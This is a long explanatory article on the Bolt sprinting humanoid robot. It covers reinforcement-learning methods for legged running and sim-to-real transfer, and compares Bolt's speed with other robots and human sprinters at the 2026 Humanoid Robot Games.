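where $\hat q$ is the target angle, $q$ the actual angle and $\dot q$ the joint's speed. The joint behaves as if a spring pulled it towards the target while a damper slowed it down. A large torque requires a large gap between target and actual angle, so a running policy often has to set targets that the joint never reaches.

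After each step, the simulation calculates a reward. For BP2, the reward for matching the commanded speed contains the term

$$e^{-2\,|v - v_{cmd}|^2}$$

which is 0.98 for an error of 0.1 metres per second, 0.14 for an error of 1, and practically zero for an error of 3. A robot that stands still when the command is 10 metres per second therefore gets almost no extra reward for speeding up to 1 metre per second, and the policy has little to learn from.

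A common solution is a curriculum, in which the commanded speed starts low and rises during training. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPRINT*, tested this on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. The robot reached 5.96 metres per second with a curriculum and 4.48 without one.

Speed is only one part of the reward. The task reward in *Push the Limit* has 21 terms, including penalties for feet that slide or come within 20 cm of each other, for torques near the motors' limits, and for abrupt changes in the commands.

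The training algorithm, which in most of these studies is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then updates the policy. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. The algorithm makes an action more likely in similar situations if it led to more reward than predicted, and less likely if it led to less. PPO limits each update because a large change based on a small batch of experience could ruin a gait that already works. In Noetix's settings, the incentive to change an action's probability disappears once that probability has changed by about 20%. A reward that comes one second later counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one, so training also favours actions that prepare for the next few steps.

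The robot needs the critic only during training, so the critic can use information that the robot lacks, such as its true forward speed. When Wei and colleagues removed this information from the critic, the top speed fell from 5.96 to 5.46 metres per second.

The physics also varies from one simulated robot to the next. In Noetix's training, the body's mass varied by up to 5 kg and its centre of mass by up to 5 cm, and every 5 to 10 seconds a push changed the robot's speed by up to 1 metre per second. A policy that copes with these variations is more likely to work on the physical robot, whose exact properties nobody knows.

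Finally, the researchers copy the finished network to the physical robot. Roboticists call this sim-to-real transfer, or zero-shot transfer if the network needs no further training. Before the transfer, Noetix tested its policy in a second simulator, Gazebo, with the same control software that runs on the robot. This is an easy way to catch a policy that relies on a quirk of the first simulator.

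The policies in *Push the Limit*, *SPRINT* and *GaitSpan* all issue 50 commands a second, a quarter as many as BP2's main controller. At that rate, Bolt would get only four or five new commands during a 0.09-second contact. Noetix's sprint shows that this can be enough at about 7 metres per second, partly because the joint controllers keep adjusting the torque between commands. It is unclear whether it would be enough at 10 metres per second.

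### Imitation and relaxation

The BP2 team's answer to the problem of getting started is to give the policy a gait to copy and then gradually let it deviate. Jin and colleagues introduced this method, imitation-relaxation reinforcement learning, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in December 2022. The robot in that work ran at 5 metres per second, which Guinness World Records' *Fastest electrically actuated quadruped robot* lists as a record. (The entry's headline figure is 18 metres per second, evidently a slip for 18 km/h.)

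BP2's reference gait doesn't come from recordings of animals. A program called a kinematic gait generator calculates how the joints should move for a given forward, sideways and turning speed, without considering the forces involved. Tao and colleagues trained the policy in two stages, with different weights on the parts of the reward:

| What the reward favours | Imitation stage | Relaxed stage |
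|---|---|---|
| Joint angles and speeds close to the reference | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Body height and tilt close to the reference | 0.1 | 0 |
| Matching the commanded speed | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Low and steady torque | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Low motor power | 0 | 0.1 |
| Smooth commands | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Little sideways leg motion when running straight | 0 | 0.1 |

In the imitation stage, the policy can earn most of the available reward by copying the reference, which gives it a stable, repeating gait. The relaxed stage continues from that policy but gives little reward for copying, so the policy can depart from the reference wherever a different motion is faster, steadier or easier on the motors.

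For BP2, the team also made the balance between imitation and speed depend on the command. The weights are

$$c_{imitation} = 0.4 - 0.3\beta, \qquad c_{speed} = 0.1 + 0.3\beta, \qquad \beta = \left(\frac{v_{cmd}}{v_{max}}\right)^{0.3}$$

with the relaxed stage's values filled in. Near standstill, imitation counts for 0.4 and speed for 0.1. The two are equal at only 10% of the maximum commanded speed. At half the maximum they are 0.16 and 0.34, and at the maximum they reach the 0.1 and 0.4 in the table. Most of the relaxation therefore happens at quite low speeds. (With the imitation stage's values, the same formula would make copying count for more at high speed, so the team presumably applied it only in the relaxed stage.)

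This arrangement makes sense because the generator ignores forces. A regular trot is a good guide for a slow robot, but at 10 metres per second the impacts and the motors' limits largely determine which motions are possible. The power term also discourages braking with the motors, because it falls five times as steeply with power a motor absorbs as with power it delivers.

Tao and colleagues don't report a version of BP2 trained without imitation, so it is hard to tell how much of its speed comes from this method.

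The method would suit Bolt because it doesn't need recordings of people sprinting, but the team would have to write a new gait generator for two legs and probably the arms. Bolt's short, quick steps in the launch clip are weak evidence that its policy isn't copying a human sprinter, since its motors or other parts of its reward could also explain them.

### Noetix's sprinting humanoid

*Push the Limit*, by researchers from Noetix and Tsinghua University, is the most useful study for understanding Bolt because its robot is about Bolt's size and the researchers tested the effect of removing each main part of their method. They describe three problems that arise when a policy has to make a humanoid sprint. They also report that foot impacts start to overwhelm the sensor readings above about 4 metres per second.

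These impacts shake the body at every step and make single readings misleading, so the policy has to use recent readings to estimate where the robot is in its stride and how fast it is moving. A basic network receives the last ten sets of readings as one long list and isn't built to use their order. The researchers added an attention module, which learns how much weight to give each moment in that history.

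They compared it with the basic network, with two older designs for handling sequences (LSTM and GRU), and with HIM, a method from earlier work. All the policies trained on commands of up to 5.5 metres per second and then had to run at 6.5 in simulation:

| Network | Straight run at a 6.5 m/s command | Turning radius at the same command |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Reached it | 24 m |
| LSTM | Reached it | About 44 m |
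| GRU | Reached it | About 53 m |
| HIM | Reached it | Fell |
| Basic network | Levelled off near 6.0 m/s | Not reported |

The basic network was only about 8% slower, so the first problem seems milder than the researchers' introduction suggests. Attention was clearly better than the older designs in the turns, but no better on the straight. Looking back over anything from 5 to 20 sets of readings also made little difference on the straight. The researchers credit most of the straight-line speed to the reward and the curriculum.

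Another problem is steering. The usual reward compares the robot's yaw rate, or how fast its body turns about the vertical axis, with the commanded rate. But a sprinting robot's trunk twists back and forth with every stride, even on a straight course. A policy trained on yaw rate loses reward for this natural twist, which also hides the slower change in the robot's heading.

Above a commanded speed of 2 metres per second, the researchers therefore rewarded the direction of travel instead:

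$$r = e^{-\epsilon/0.49} - 0.1\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = 1 - \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the direction the robot is moving and the direction it should be moving. The reward is 0.97 at 10 degrees off course, 0.03 at 90 degrees and −0.18 when the robot runs the wrong way. The exponential is almost flat when the robot is far off course, so the second part rewards improvement early in training. The direction of travel is a much steadier signal than yaw rate because a heavy body can't change course quickly, and the sideways forces of the left and right steps mostly cancel out.

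The researchers told two simulated robots, one trained with the heading reward and the other with the yaw-rate reward, to run at 6.5 metres per second while turning at 0.35 radians per second. Ideally, this would produce a circle with a radius of 18.6 metres. The first robot's circle had a radius of 24.2 metres, and the second's had a radius of 146.7 metres. The bends of a standard athletics track have a radius of about 37 metres, so only the first robot could have followed one. It also leaned about 13 degrees into the turn, although its reward did not specify a lean. Balance at that speed and radius requires a lean of about 10 degrees.

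The researchers used adversarial motion priors, in which another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the robot's movements from recorded human movements. The policy earns a style reward when the discriminator classifies its movements as human. This reward made up a fifth of the total. The researchers did not let it go negative, because a policy that could be penalised for style learned to avoid the penalty by ending its episodes early.

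Noetix's recordings covered standing, turning on the spot, walking and running. A single discriminator for all four rates whether a movement resembles some recording, not whether it matches the command. With this setup, a robot told to turn on the spot at 0.6 radians per second turned at 0.08 and kept both feet on the ground 97% of the time. Standing still already looked human, so the policy gained little from learning to step around. With a separate discriminator for each skill, the robot turned at 0.59 radians per second, and its walking and running were also closer to the recordings. A robot that only sprints might not have this problem.

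The researchers commanded the robot to run at 7.0 metres per second for its 100-metre sprint, which took 14 seconds. They measured the distance on an athletics track with a tape and took the time from video timestamps. The average speed of 7.14 metres per second was slightly higher than the command, which would be odd for a run from a standing start. Either the robot ran faster than commanded or it was already moving when the timing began, but the paper doesn't describe the start.

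### How much motion data a running robot needs

In simulation at still higher speeds, Noetix's robot drifted away from its recordings, crouching and swinging its arms in an exaggerated way. The researchers call finding suitable reference motions for such speeds an open problem. Three other studies of humanoid running used much less data than Noetix's 268 seconds.

Wei and colleagues used five motions totalling 14 seconds, the fastest a run at 3.4 metres per second. Running repeats itself, so they described each motion by its frequency, the number of complete two-step cycles per second. They trained a network to produce the angles of ten joints from the frequency and the point in the cycle. Its inputs are sines and cosines at one to six times the base frequency, which can describe a repeating movement in some detail.

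The network can also produce motions for frequencies not in the data. The fastest recording has 1.58 cycles per second, and the researchers went up to 2.3 for 6 metres per second. The joints swing through almost the same range at both frequencies, so the reference for 6 metres per second is roughly the recorded run played faster. The robot would take 4.6 steps per second, each about 1.3 metres long, compared with 3.2 steps per second of 1.1 metres each in the recording.

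A policy trained by reinforcement learning then adds corrections to this reference:

$$q_{target} = q_{ref} + \alpha\,a$$

where $a$ is the correction and $\alpha$ a fixed scale. The policy only has to learn how to keep the motion balanced, which makes training faster. It took about 6.5 hours on a single graphics card.

When commanded to run at 6 metres per second, the physical G1 averaged 5.91, compared with 5.96 in simulation. The match is impressive, but the paper doesn't explain how the team measured the real robot's speed.

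Rewarding the G1 for staying close to the reference made its running look more natural, but not faster. When Wei and colleagues removed that reward, the simulated robot reached 6.06 metres per second with a much less human gait. The reference itself may still have helped with speed, because the policy's corrections apparently still started from it.

They also report that a standard controller with adversarial motion priors reached only 4.75 metres per second on the same robot and took 37 hours to train. Noetix's result shows that this weakness isn't inherent in the technique, although Noetix used a larger robot and more data, and made several modifications.

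In *Chasing Autonomy*, Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026) used an optimiser to turn a single human demonstration into a library of repeating motions that satisfy the physical constraints of their G1 robot. The robot ran at up to 3.3 metres per second and covered hundreds of metres outdoors. Policies that followed the optimised motions performed best in their comparisons.

Lin and colleagues trained the controller without human recordings, starting from a policy that could walk at up to 1 metre per second, which they left unchanged. One of the policy's inputs is a clock that marks the current point in the stride. They ran this clock at 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times its normal rate to get four versions of each command. Another network learned how to mix these versions at each speed, and a further network added corrections. The reward modelled each leg as a spring and favoured compression, rebound,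 flight and a landing with little horizontal foot speed.

The researchers trained this system on commands of up to 2.2 metres per second and tested it at up to 2.5. In simulation, the robots fully left the ground between steps at the higher speeds and still followed the commands well. When the researchers instead kept training the walking policy at higher speeds, the robot ended up stepping in place. Training from scratch didn't produce a clear run either.

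| Study | Robot | Motion data | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Push the Limit* | Noetix humanoid, 1.8 m | 268 s of human motion | 7.14 m/s, average over 100 m |
| Wei and colleagues | Unitree G1 | 14 s of human motion, up to 3.4 m/s | 5.91 m/s, average at a steady command |
| Olkin and colleagues | Unitree G1 | One human demonstration | 3.3 m/s |
| Lin and colleagues | Unitree G1 and two Booster humanoids | None, but an existing walking policy | 2.5 m/s, commanded in simulation |
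| Tao and colleagues | BP2, four legs | None, but a generated gait | 10.74 m/s outdoors, 13.2 m/s on a treadmill |

The humanoids trained on more data ran faster, but the data is probably not the main cause. BP2, the fastest robot in the table, used no recordings. Noetix also trained a 1.36-metre humanoid with the same method, and it averaged only 4.55 metres per second, slower than the G1 that learned from 14 seconds of motion. Noetix attributes the difference between its two robots to the smaller one's weaker motors. GaitSpan aimed to get from walking to running with one policy, not to set a speed record.

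Motion data seems to help mainly by giving the policy a workable starting gait and a natural style. Bolt's developers could have reached high speed without recordings of human sprinters.

### Why fast policies fail on real robots

Tao and colleagues write that policies that run fast in simulation often perform much worse on the physical robot. Most of the causes are also present at walking speed, but they reduce performance less there.

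A simple motor model lets a simulated joint produce its peak torque at any speed, so the policy may learn a gait that needs torque the real motor can't supply. On the robot, the leg then lags and lands in the wrong place. Shin and colleagues included the motors' torque-speed limits in training so that the policy doesn't learn from motions the real robot couldn't perform.

More accurate models have made robots much faster. According to Tao and colleagues, modelling realistic motor limits raised Hound's speed by 44%, and a learned model of ANYmal's actuators helped that robot beat its previous record by 25%. Another group raised the speed of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot from 3.8 to 5.2 metres per second by adjusting their simulation until it matched measurements of the robot. These robots got faster without stronger motors, so poor models had been keeping them below the speeds they could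 physically reach.

Contact with the ground is harder to model. In the calculations behind BP2's design, a landing takes no time at all. The robot's posture stays the same while its speeds jump by $\Delta\dot{\mathbf q}$, according to

$$\mathbf{M}\,\Delta\dot{\mathbf q} = \mathbf{J}^T\boldsymbol\Lambda$$

where $\boldsymbol\Lambda$ is the impulse from the ground, and $\mathbf M$ and $\mathbf J$ are the same matrices as in the equation of motion. A real foot compresses, slips a little and perhaps bounces over several thousandths of a second. For a walking robot, this is a tiny part of each contact. For a robot whose foot is on the ground for only 0.09 seconds, it is a significant part, and errors in one landing carry over into the next. The simulators in these humanoid studies also advance in steps of 0.005 seconds, half the landing error that would cut Bolt's next flight almost in half by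 the earlier estimate.

Delay has a similar effect, because a basic simulation leaves out the time a real robot takes to respond. If this delay is 0.02 seconds, a robot walking at 1 metre per second moves 2 cm before a command takes effect. At 10 metres per second it moves 20 cm, and Bolt's leg would sweep through about 13 degrees. A correction that was right when the policy calculated it can push the robot the wrong way by the time it takes effect.

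*Push the Limit* added random delays of up to 0.02 seconds during training so that the policy could not depend on an instant response. Lin and colleagues also randomised the delay, along with ground friction and the strength of the joint controllers.

A policy that has to cope with slippery ground, a slow response and an extra 5 kg will probably settle on a more cautious gait than one trained for a single, well-measured robot, so for a speed record it may be better to measure the robot carefully and randomise less. A treadmill makes this easier because the surface is the same at every step and the team can measure its grip and springiness in advance. A policy tuned this way could run very fast on the belt but fall on an ordinary track.

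## Bolt compared with other running robots and human sprinters

Bolt's peak of 10 metres per second stood out in February 2026, but other humanoids soon overtook it. That August, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds. It averaged 11.6 metres per second from a standing start, higher than the robot Bolt's peak at launch.

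| Robot | Date | Height or class | Speed or time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST Raptor | 2014 | Two legs and a tail | 12.8 m/s peak | Treadmill, apparently with a support |
| Cassie | 2022 | Two legs, no upper body | 100 m in 24.73 s | Track, free |
| Winner of the 2025 Games | August 2025 | Humanoid | 100 m in 21.50 s | Indoor track, free |
| Bolt | February 2026 | 175 cm | 10 m/s peak | Treadmill, power source unpublished |
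| Unitree H1 | April 2026 | Legs of 0.8 m | 10 m/s peak | 100-metre test run |
| Bolt | April 2026 | Probably a newer version | Over 11 m/s peak | Laboratory |
| Unitree Superman | August 2026 | Unpublished | 12.66 m/s peak | Unpublished |
| Honor Lightning | August 2026 | Legs of 1.05 m | 100 m in 9.32 s, 14.5 m/s peak | Practice run |
| Tiangong Ultra | 22 August 2026 | 1.8 m, large class | 100 m in 9.39 s | Race, heat |
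| Honor Lightning | 25 August 2026 | Large class | 100 m in 8.94 s | Race, semi-final |
| Tiangong Ultra | 25 August 2026 | Large class | 100 m in 8.86 s | Race, semi-final |
| Tiangong Ultra | 26 August 2026 | Large class | 100 m in 8.64 s | Race, final |

### What "fastest" covered in February 2026

Raptor, a two-legged robot that KAIST built in 2014, was faster than Bolt, reaching 46 km/h (12.8 metres per second). Its designers modelled it on the velociraptor and gave it blade-shaped legs of carbon and epoxy and a tail for balance. HIC-ZJU and MirrorMe limited their claims to humanoids, so Raptor doesn't contradict them.

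Robots that had covered a measured distance were much slower. Cassie's Guinness record of 24.73 seconds for 100 metres is an average of 4.0 metres per second, though Cassie also had to stop and stand still afterwards without falling. The best 100-metre time at the first Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2025, was 21.50 seconds, according to CCTV News. By the formula used earlier for BP2, a robot needs a top speed of about 4.9 metres per second to run that time, which is about half Bolt's claimed peak.

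MirrorMe was therefore probably right in February to call Bolt the world's fastest humanoid, if "fastest" means the highest speed reached on a treadmill. Nobody could say whether Bolt was also the fastest over 100 metres, because it had no recorded time for that distance.

The press did not track earlier records carefully. CnTechPost's *Unitree robot hits 10 m/s to break world record, nearing Usain Bolt's speed* (2026) gives the previous humanoid record as 3.3 metres per second, set by Unitree's H1 in August 2025. That can't be right, because the winner of the 100 metres at that month's Games averaged 4.7 metres per second.

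### Higher peaks from April to August

Unitree, one of China's largest makers of humanoids, announced on 11 April 2026 that its H1 had peaked at 10 metres per second in a 100-metre sprint test. The company called this a world record, but it only equalled Bolt's figure. The H1 was faster for its size, because its 0.8-metre legs give it a Froude number of about 12.7 at that speed, compared with about 11 for Bolt. The sprint test also suggests that the H1 ran over real ground, which would make its result the better one.

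In August, Unitree reported a peak speed of 12.66 metres per second for a new humanoid called Superman. According to TechNode's *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026), the company hadn't disclosed the surface, the load or whether the result was repeatable.

Lightning, a humanoid from the Chinese smartphone maker Honor, has the highest claimed peak speed, 14.5 metres per second. *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* (Ibrahim and Chan, 2026) reports Honor's claim that Lightning reached this speed while running 100 metres in 9.32 seconds in a trial before the Games. The speed and time are consistent if Lightning accelerated at about 3 metres per second squared, a little faster than BP2's 2.38.

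Honor rebuilt Lightning for sprinting after it won the Beijing half-marathon in April. Majumdar (2026) reported in *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record* that the robot was 169 cm tall with 95 cm legs when it won, and that Honor then lengthened the legs to 105 cm. If the rest of the robot stayed the same, its legs now make up 59% of its height, compared with 53% in the human runners whom Dorn and colleagues measured. At 14.5 metres per second, the longer legs have to sweep at about 13.8 radians per second, while the old ones would have needed 15.3. Lightning's Froude number at that speed is about 20, compared with about 15 for Usain Bolt, so Lightning was faster relative to leg length as well as in metres per second.

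### The races in Beijing

The second Games had 666 teams and more than 2,000 robots, four times as many robots as the first, according to Beijing Daily's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026). In a 100-metre heat on the opening night, Lightning led from the start until a Tiangong Ultra overtook it near the line (曹, *机器人运动会百米跑进9秒39，打破博尔特纪录*, 2026). Tiangong Ultra finished in 9.39 seconds and Lightning in 9.47, both faster than the human record.

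Three days later, Lightning ran 8.94 seconds in the semi-finals and a Tiangong Ultra then ran 8.86, according to 快科技's *8.86秒轻松超越博尔特！人形机器人百米竞速再次刷新纪录* (2026). The 8.64-second run came in the final on 26 August. No faster time by a humanoid appears to have been published by early December 2026.

Several teams raced Tiangong Ultra, a model made by the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics (X-Humanoid). Team Tianzhuo ran the 9.39 and team Tianjiao ran the 8.64, so the improvement over the five days may not have come from a single machine.

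杨, 李 and 左 (2026) reported on 25 August, in *世界人形机器人运动会在京开赛 浙企产业链上“抢C位”*, that MirrorMe had taken part in the sprint events at the Games with Bolt, but they gave no time. Their report makes it less likely that Bolt withdrew early. X-Humanoid's teams came first and second in the large-class final, according to Caijing's *北京人形包揽机器人运动会百米决赛冠亚军* (2026), and Lightning's team came third. If Bolt was in the final, it finished fourth or fifth, under one of the two team names in Xinhua's list whose makers are unclear.

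A low placing would be consistent with Bolt's published speed. If Bolt could match its April peak of 11 metres per second on the track, the formula would give a time of 11.4 seconds with BP2's acceleration and 10.2 seconds with a trained sprinter's. Even the faster time is more than a second and a half behind the winner's.

### What a timed race adds to a peak speed

A company can film many attempts on a treadmill and publish the best one. In a race against other robots, it gets one attempt per round and doesn't control the track or the timing. A robot that stumbles at the start or drifts out of its lane loses, however fast it ran in the laboratory. Some robots in Beijing collapsed when the gun went off, according to Yicai's *百米快过博尔特，难逃“翻车”名场面* (2026).

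Claimed peak speeds predict race times poorly. Tiangong Ultra won, although its makers seem to have published no peak speed for it. Unitree claimed 12.66 metres per second for Superman a few days before the Games, but 杨 and colleagues reported that Unitree's time in the 100 metres was 12.41 seconds. A robot with Superman's claimed top speed and BP2's acceleration should take about 10.6 seconds. Unitree may have raced a different robot or had a bad start, or Superman may be slower on a track than in the test that produced the claim.

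Race times also have a weakness, because they combine several abilities in one number. A faster robot that reacts late to the gun can get the same time as a slower one that reacts at once. Judging how well a robot runs requires split times or a good video, and the organisers don't appear to have published splits.

### Tiangong Ultra's run and Usain Bolt's record

Bolt's speed matches that of a good sprinter but is well short of a champion's, based on the measurements of sprinters described earlier. Shah (2026) wrote in *Chinese robot 'Bolt' sprints 10 meters per second, outrunning humans* that Bolt could outsprint most humans, which is very likely true of its top speed.

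Tiangong Ultra is the better match for Usain Bolt, since both have an official time. Reuters asked sports scientists and roboticists to compare them, in a report published as AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026). The details of the robot's start and steps come from its 9.39-second heat, not from the faster final:

| Phase | Usain Bolt, 9.58 s | Tiangong Ultra, 9.39 s |
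|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the gun | 0.146 s | Almost 1 s |
| First 5 metres | Ahead by almost 2 s (estimate) | Behind |
| Steps over 100 metres | 41 | More than 50 |
| Top speed | About 12.3 m/s | Unpublished |
| Final 20 metres | Slows slightly | No visible slowing |

The robot apparently failed to register the starting signal and stood still for almost a second. If so, it covered the 100 metres in about 8.4 seconds once it was moving, compared with 9.43 for Usain Bolt. The winning time fell by 0.75 seconds between the heat and the final, which a quicker reaction alone could explain.

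Iain Hunter, a sport scientist at Brigham Young University who works with the American athletics federation, estimates that Usain Bolt would have reached the 5-metre mark almost two seconds before Tiangong Ultra. Usain Bolt pushed off from starting blocks, which let a sprinter lean far forward and push backwards hard, while Tiangong Ultra starts upright. Hunter thinks robots could get much faster if they used blocks.

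That gap looks too large. Usain Bolt takes roughly 1.3 seconds to cover 5 metres, including his reaction, so the robot would have taken about 3.2 seconds. That would leave it 6.2 seconds for the remaining 95 metres, an average of more than 15 metres per second, even though it was still accelerating for part of the way. Honor claims a peak of only 14.5 metres per second for Lightning, which finished just 0.08 seconds behind the robot. The robot lost most of a second by reacting late and more time by accelerating slowly, but the total was probably less than two seconds.

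The 8.64-second final gives a rough estimate of Tiangong Ultra's top speed. If it accelerated at 4.8 metres per second squared, like the trained sprinter in Tao and colleagues' tests, it needed a top speed of 13.9 metres per second. At 4 metres per second squared it needed 14.7, and at 3 it needed 17.4. Any delay at the gun would raise these figures. Its top speed was therefore probably at least 14 metres per second, well above Usain Bolt's.

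**Steps.** Usain Bolt's 41 steps averaged 2.44 metres, at about 4.3 steps a second. Tiangong Ultra took at least 50 steps in about 8.4 seconds of running, or about 6 a second or more, and its steps averaged at most 2 metres. The launch video of the robot Bolt also shows short, quick steps, and Tiangong Ultra's rate makes the earlier guess of 5.5 steps a second for Bolt look reasonable.

Park Suhan, a robotics professor at Kwangwoon University in South Korea, thinks this gait reflects what the motors do best rather than an attempt to run like a person. Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist at Mahidol University in Thailand, said short steps help a robot keep its balance. Both explanations are probably right, since quick steps also reduce the force on each leg.

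Even the best sprinters slow down in the final 20 metres as their nerves and muscles tire, said Matt Bundle, a biomechanics expert at the University of Montana. In the race video, the robot holds its highest speed to the line.

This advantage is worth little over 100 metres. Usain Bolt ran the last 20 metres of his record in 1.66 seconds, and at his peak speed they would have taken 1.63. Fatigue at the end added only a few hundredths of a second to his time, and the robot won because its top speed was much higher.

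Fatigue matters far more in longer races:

| Distance | Fastest humanoid in 2026 | Men's world record | Difference in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 10% |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 11% |
| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.6 s | 3 min 26 s | 31% |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s | 12% |

Tiangong Ultra won the first three races in August, and Lightning ran the half-marathon in April. The margin was smaller in the half-marathon, possibly because it took place earlier and because running 21 km is demanding on batteries and cooling.

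The 1,500 metres is the most telling result for Bolt because, six months after Bolt's launch, three robots averaged about 10 metres per second over that distance, on the ground and from a standing start. The winner averaged 10.6 metres per second, and the next two robots finished in 2 minutes 30.00 seconds and 2 minutes 30.22 seconds, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026).

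### Lighter robots and a heavier Bolt

X-Humanoid made Tiangong Ultra faster partly by removing weight. Guo Yijie, a manager there, told Reuters that the developers had redesigned parts of the torso and waist to be lighter and improved the motors, the joints' range of movement and the control software. Scott Walter, an analyst at the robotics investment fund RoboStrategy, told Live Science that the record-setting robots had fewer joints in the arms, hips and ankles, and no hands. The designers could also move some of the remaining weight higher up the limbs.

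Walter called these robots "barely humanoid" and said that they could only accelerate in a straight line. The second remark is too strong for the Tiangong Ultra model as a whole, which also won the 400 and 1,500 metres, where the robots had to run bends. Tang Jian, X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, told Yicai that poorly controlled robots can easily be thrown outwards in a bend. His team spent a lot of time on this problem, and the robot now lowers its body as it turns. Walter's description may still fit the machines that teams prepared only for the 100 metres.

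CCTV News pointed out before the Games that MirrorMe had given Bolt an adult man's height and weight while many racing robots were getting lighter. 快科技 lists Tiangong Ultra at 1.8 metres and 55 kg, though that may describe an earlier version. With the same step timing, Bolt at 80 kg has to push on the ground 45% harder than a 55 kg robot, so it needs stronger motors to run at the same speed.

The team told CCTV News that human proportions make it easier to apply what biologists know about running. It gave Bolt ankles and foot arches that help the front of the foot meet the ground. The team also said the robot had learned in simulation from the movements and race tactics of Olympic champions. If so, Bolt's controller used human sprinting as a model, even though the robot takes short, quick steps.

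Race speed is a poor measure of how well this approach works. If the aim is a robot that runs like a person, Bolt could succeed and still lose to a lighter machine with fewer joints. But MirrorMe advertised Bolt as the world's fastest humanoid, and by August that title had clearly passed to others.

### The forecasts of a sub-10-second run

In March 2026, Unitree founder Wang Xingxing told a business forum in Yabuli, north-eastern China, that humanoids "may run faster than humans" by around the middle of the year, with 100-metre times below 10 seconds (*Chinese robotics founder says humanoids could outrun humans within months*, 2026). CnTechPost's *Unitree founder says humanoid robots will run faster than Usain Bolt* (2026) stated the prediction more firmly, changing "may" to "will".

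Unitree's H1 reached 10 metres per second in April, but a robot that starts from rest needs a higher top speed to run 100 metres in under 10 seconds. The Standard's *Unitree H1 sets 10ms global speed record* was therefore premature in saying that the prediction of a sub-10-second run had come true.

The first published times below 10 seconds came in August, from Lightning's practice run and then Tiangong Ultra's heat on the 22nd. Wang Xingxing predicted the speed correctly, but two of his competitors were the first to reach it, less than two months later than he had predicted.

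Five months earlier, in October 2025, Wang Chuang, an executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, had made a more exact forecast. He told Yicai, in *Androids Will Run Faster Than Usain Bolt Next Year, Expert Says*, that robots would beat Usain Bolt at the next Humanoid Robot Games. The best humanoid time at the Games was then 21.50 seconds. He reasoned that robots can improve very quickly once manufacturers optimise them for a single task such as running, and the stripped-down machines in Beijing proved him right.

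## What a fast humanoid can be used for

MirrorMe and its partners want Bolt to train with athletes. Jiang wrote at the launch that the team hopes Bolt will give Chinese athletes a real high-speed opponent and help them get past training plateaus. The company called it a "steel sparring partner", according to Mugglehead. MirrorMe and its partners also expect Bolt's technology to help with emergency response, industrial inspection and dangerous work.

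The developers also make a less direct argument, comparing running robots with Formula 1 cars. They say speed exposes weak parts, engineers improve them, and the improved parts later reach ordinary products. If they are right, Bolt could be worth building even if nobody needs a humanoid that runs at 10 metres per second.

### Pacing athletes

Jin Yongbin has said that 10 metres per second is not yet enough to pace professional sprinters. Usain Bolt's top speed was more than 2 metres per second higher. At its launch speed, the robot could pace a good club sprinter who runs 100 metres in about 11 seconds.

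Bolt looks much better suited to longer races. The men's world records average 9.3 metres per second for 400 metres and 7.3 for 1,500 metres. If Bolt can run 400 metres at 10 metres per second, as Wang Hongtao told investors, and can do so on a track, it is fast enough to lead any runner in the world at those distances.

If Bolt accelerates as slowly as BP2, it would need a rolling start, setting off early from further back.

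A robot training partner also has to be better than the alternatives. Some athletics tracks have lights along the inside edge that flash in sequence at a chosen pace, without the risk of a robot falling on an athlete. A humanoid could run in the next lane and speed up when the athlete does, which might help with motivation. No trial of Bolt with athletes appears to be public. Mugglehead reported that the company still wanted to improve Bolt's endurance, precision and repeated sprints, all of which a training partner needs.

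### Emergencies and inspection

Speed would save time in an emergency if the robot had a long, clear path. At 10 metres per second it covers 500 metres in 50 seconds, compared with about 6 minutes at a walk. But a robot has to slow down for stairs, rubble and doors, and an inspection robot can't examine things well while sprinting.

MirrorMe already sells a four-legged robot, Apollo, for this work. Gasgoo's *MirrorMe Technology Officially Launches Quadruped Robot "Apollo"* describes a waterproof machine for power-line inspection, factory work and high-risk emergencies. It climbs continuous stairs and crosses rubble, and a version with wheels on its legs carries 70 kg. KrASIA's *After breaking Boston Dynamics' record, China's Mirror Me targets new frontiers* reports that Apollo runs for up to five hours, or four with a 20 kg load, and works in extreme cold. Neither article mentions Apollo's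 speed, so MirrorMe evidently expects customers to care more about endurance, payload and terrain.

Four-legged robots are also safer on rubble, because they can keep several feet on the ground while testing the next foothold. A humanoid makes more sense for jobs that need hands at human height, such as opening a valve.

According to 金融界, MirrorMe is moving into dangerous work through teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, and is collecting data from those jobs. Sprinting is hard to control remotely because, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, a robot running at 10 metres per second would be 2 metres ahead of where the operator saw it.

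### The Formula 1 argument

The first half of the Formula 1 argument is sound. BP2's early shins kept breaking at speed, and a slower robot might never have revealed this weakness.

There is much less evidence that the improved parts reach ordinary products. MirrorMe launched Apollo on 22 January 2026, eleven days before it unveiled Bolt, so any racing parts in the first Apollos more likely came from BP2 than from Bolt. Neither Gasgoo nor KrASIA names a part in Apollo that came from a faster robot.

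The company's consumer robot, BAOBAO, has even less to do with sprinting. It follows people around the home on four legs and switches to a humanoid form, in which it can sit at a table while a child studies. Gadget Flow's *BAOBAO at CES 2026* describes it telling stories and playing songs. Its joints may well be based partly on the team's earlier work on compact motors, but developing them would not require a record-breaking sprinter.

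MirrorMe brought Bolt to the World Robot Conference in August 2026 but seems to have built its displays around other products. Six BAOBAO robots performed in the opening ceremony. A robotic hand played Beethoven's Fifth Symphony on the piano. The main interactive exhibit on the company's stand was Black Panther X, a four-legged robot that visitors could assemble from motor, trunk and leg modules. 金融界 lists Bolt among the exhibits but doesn't describe what it did there.

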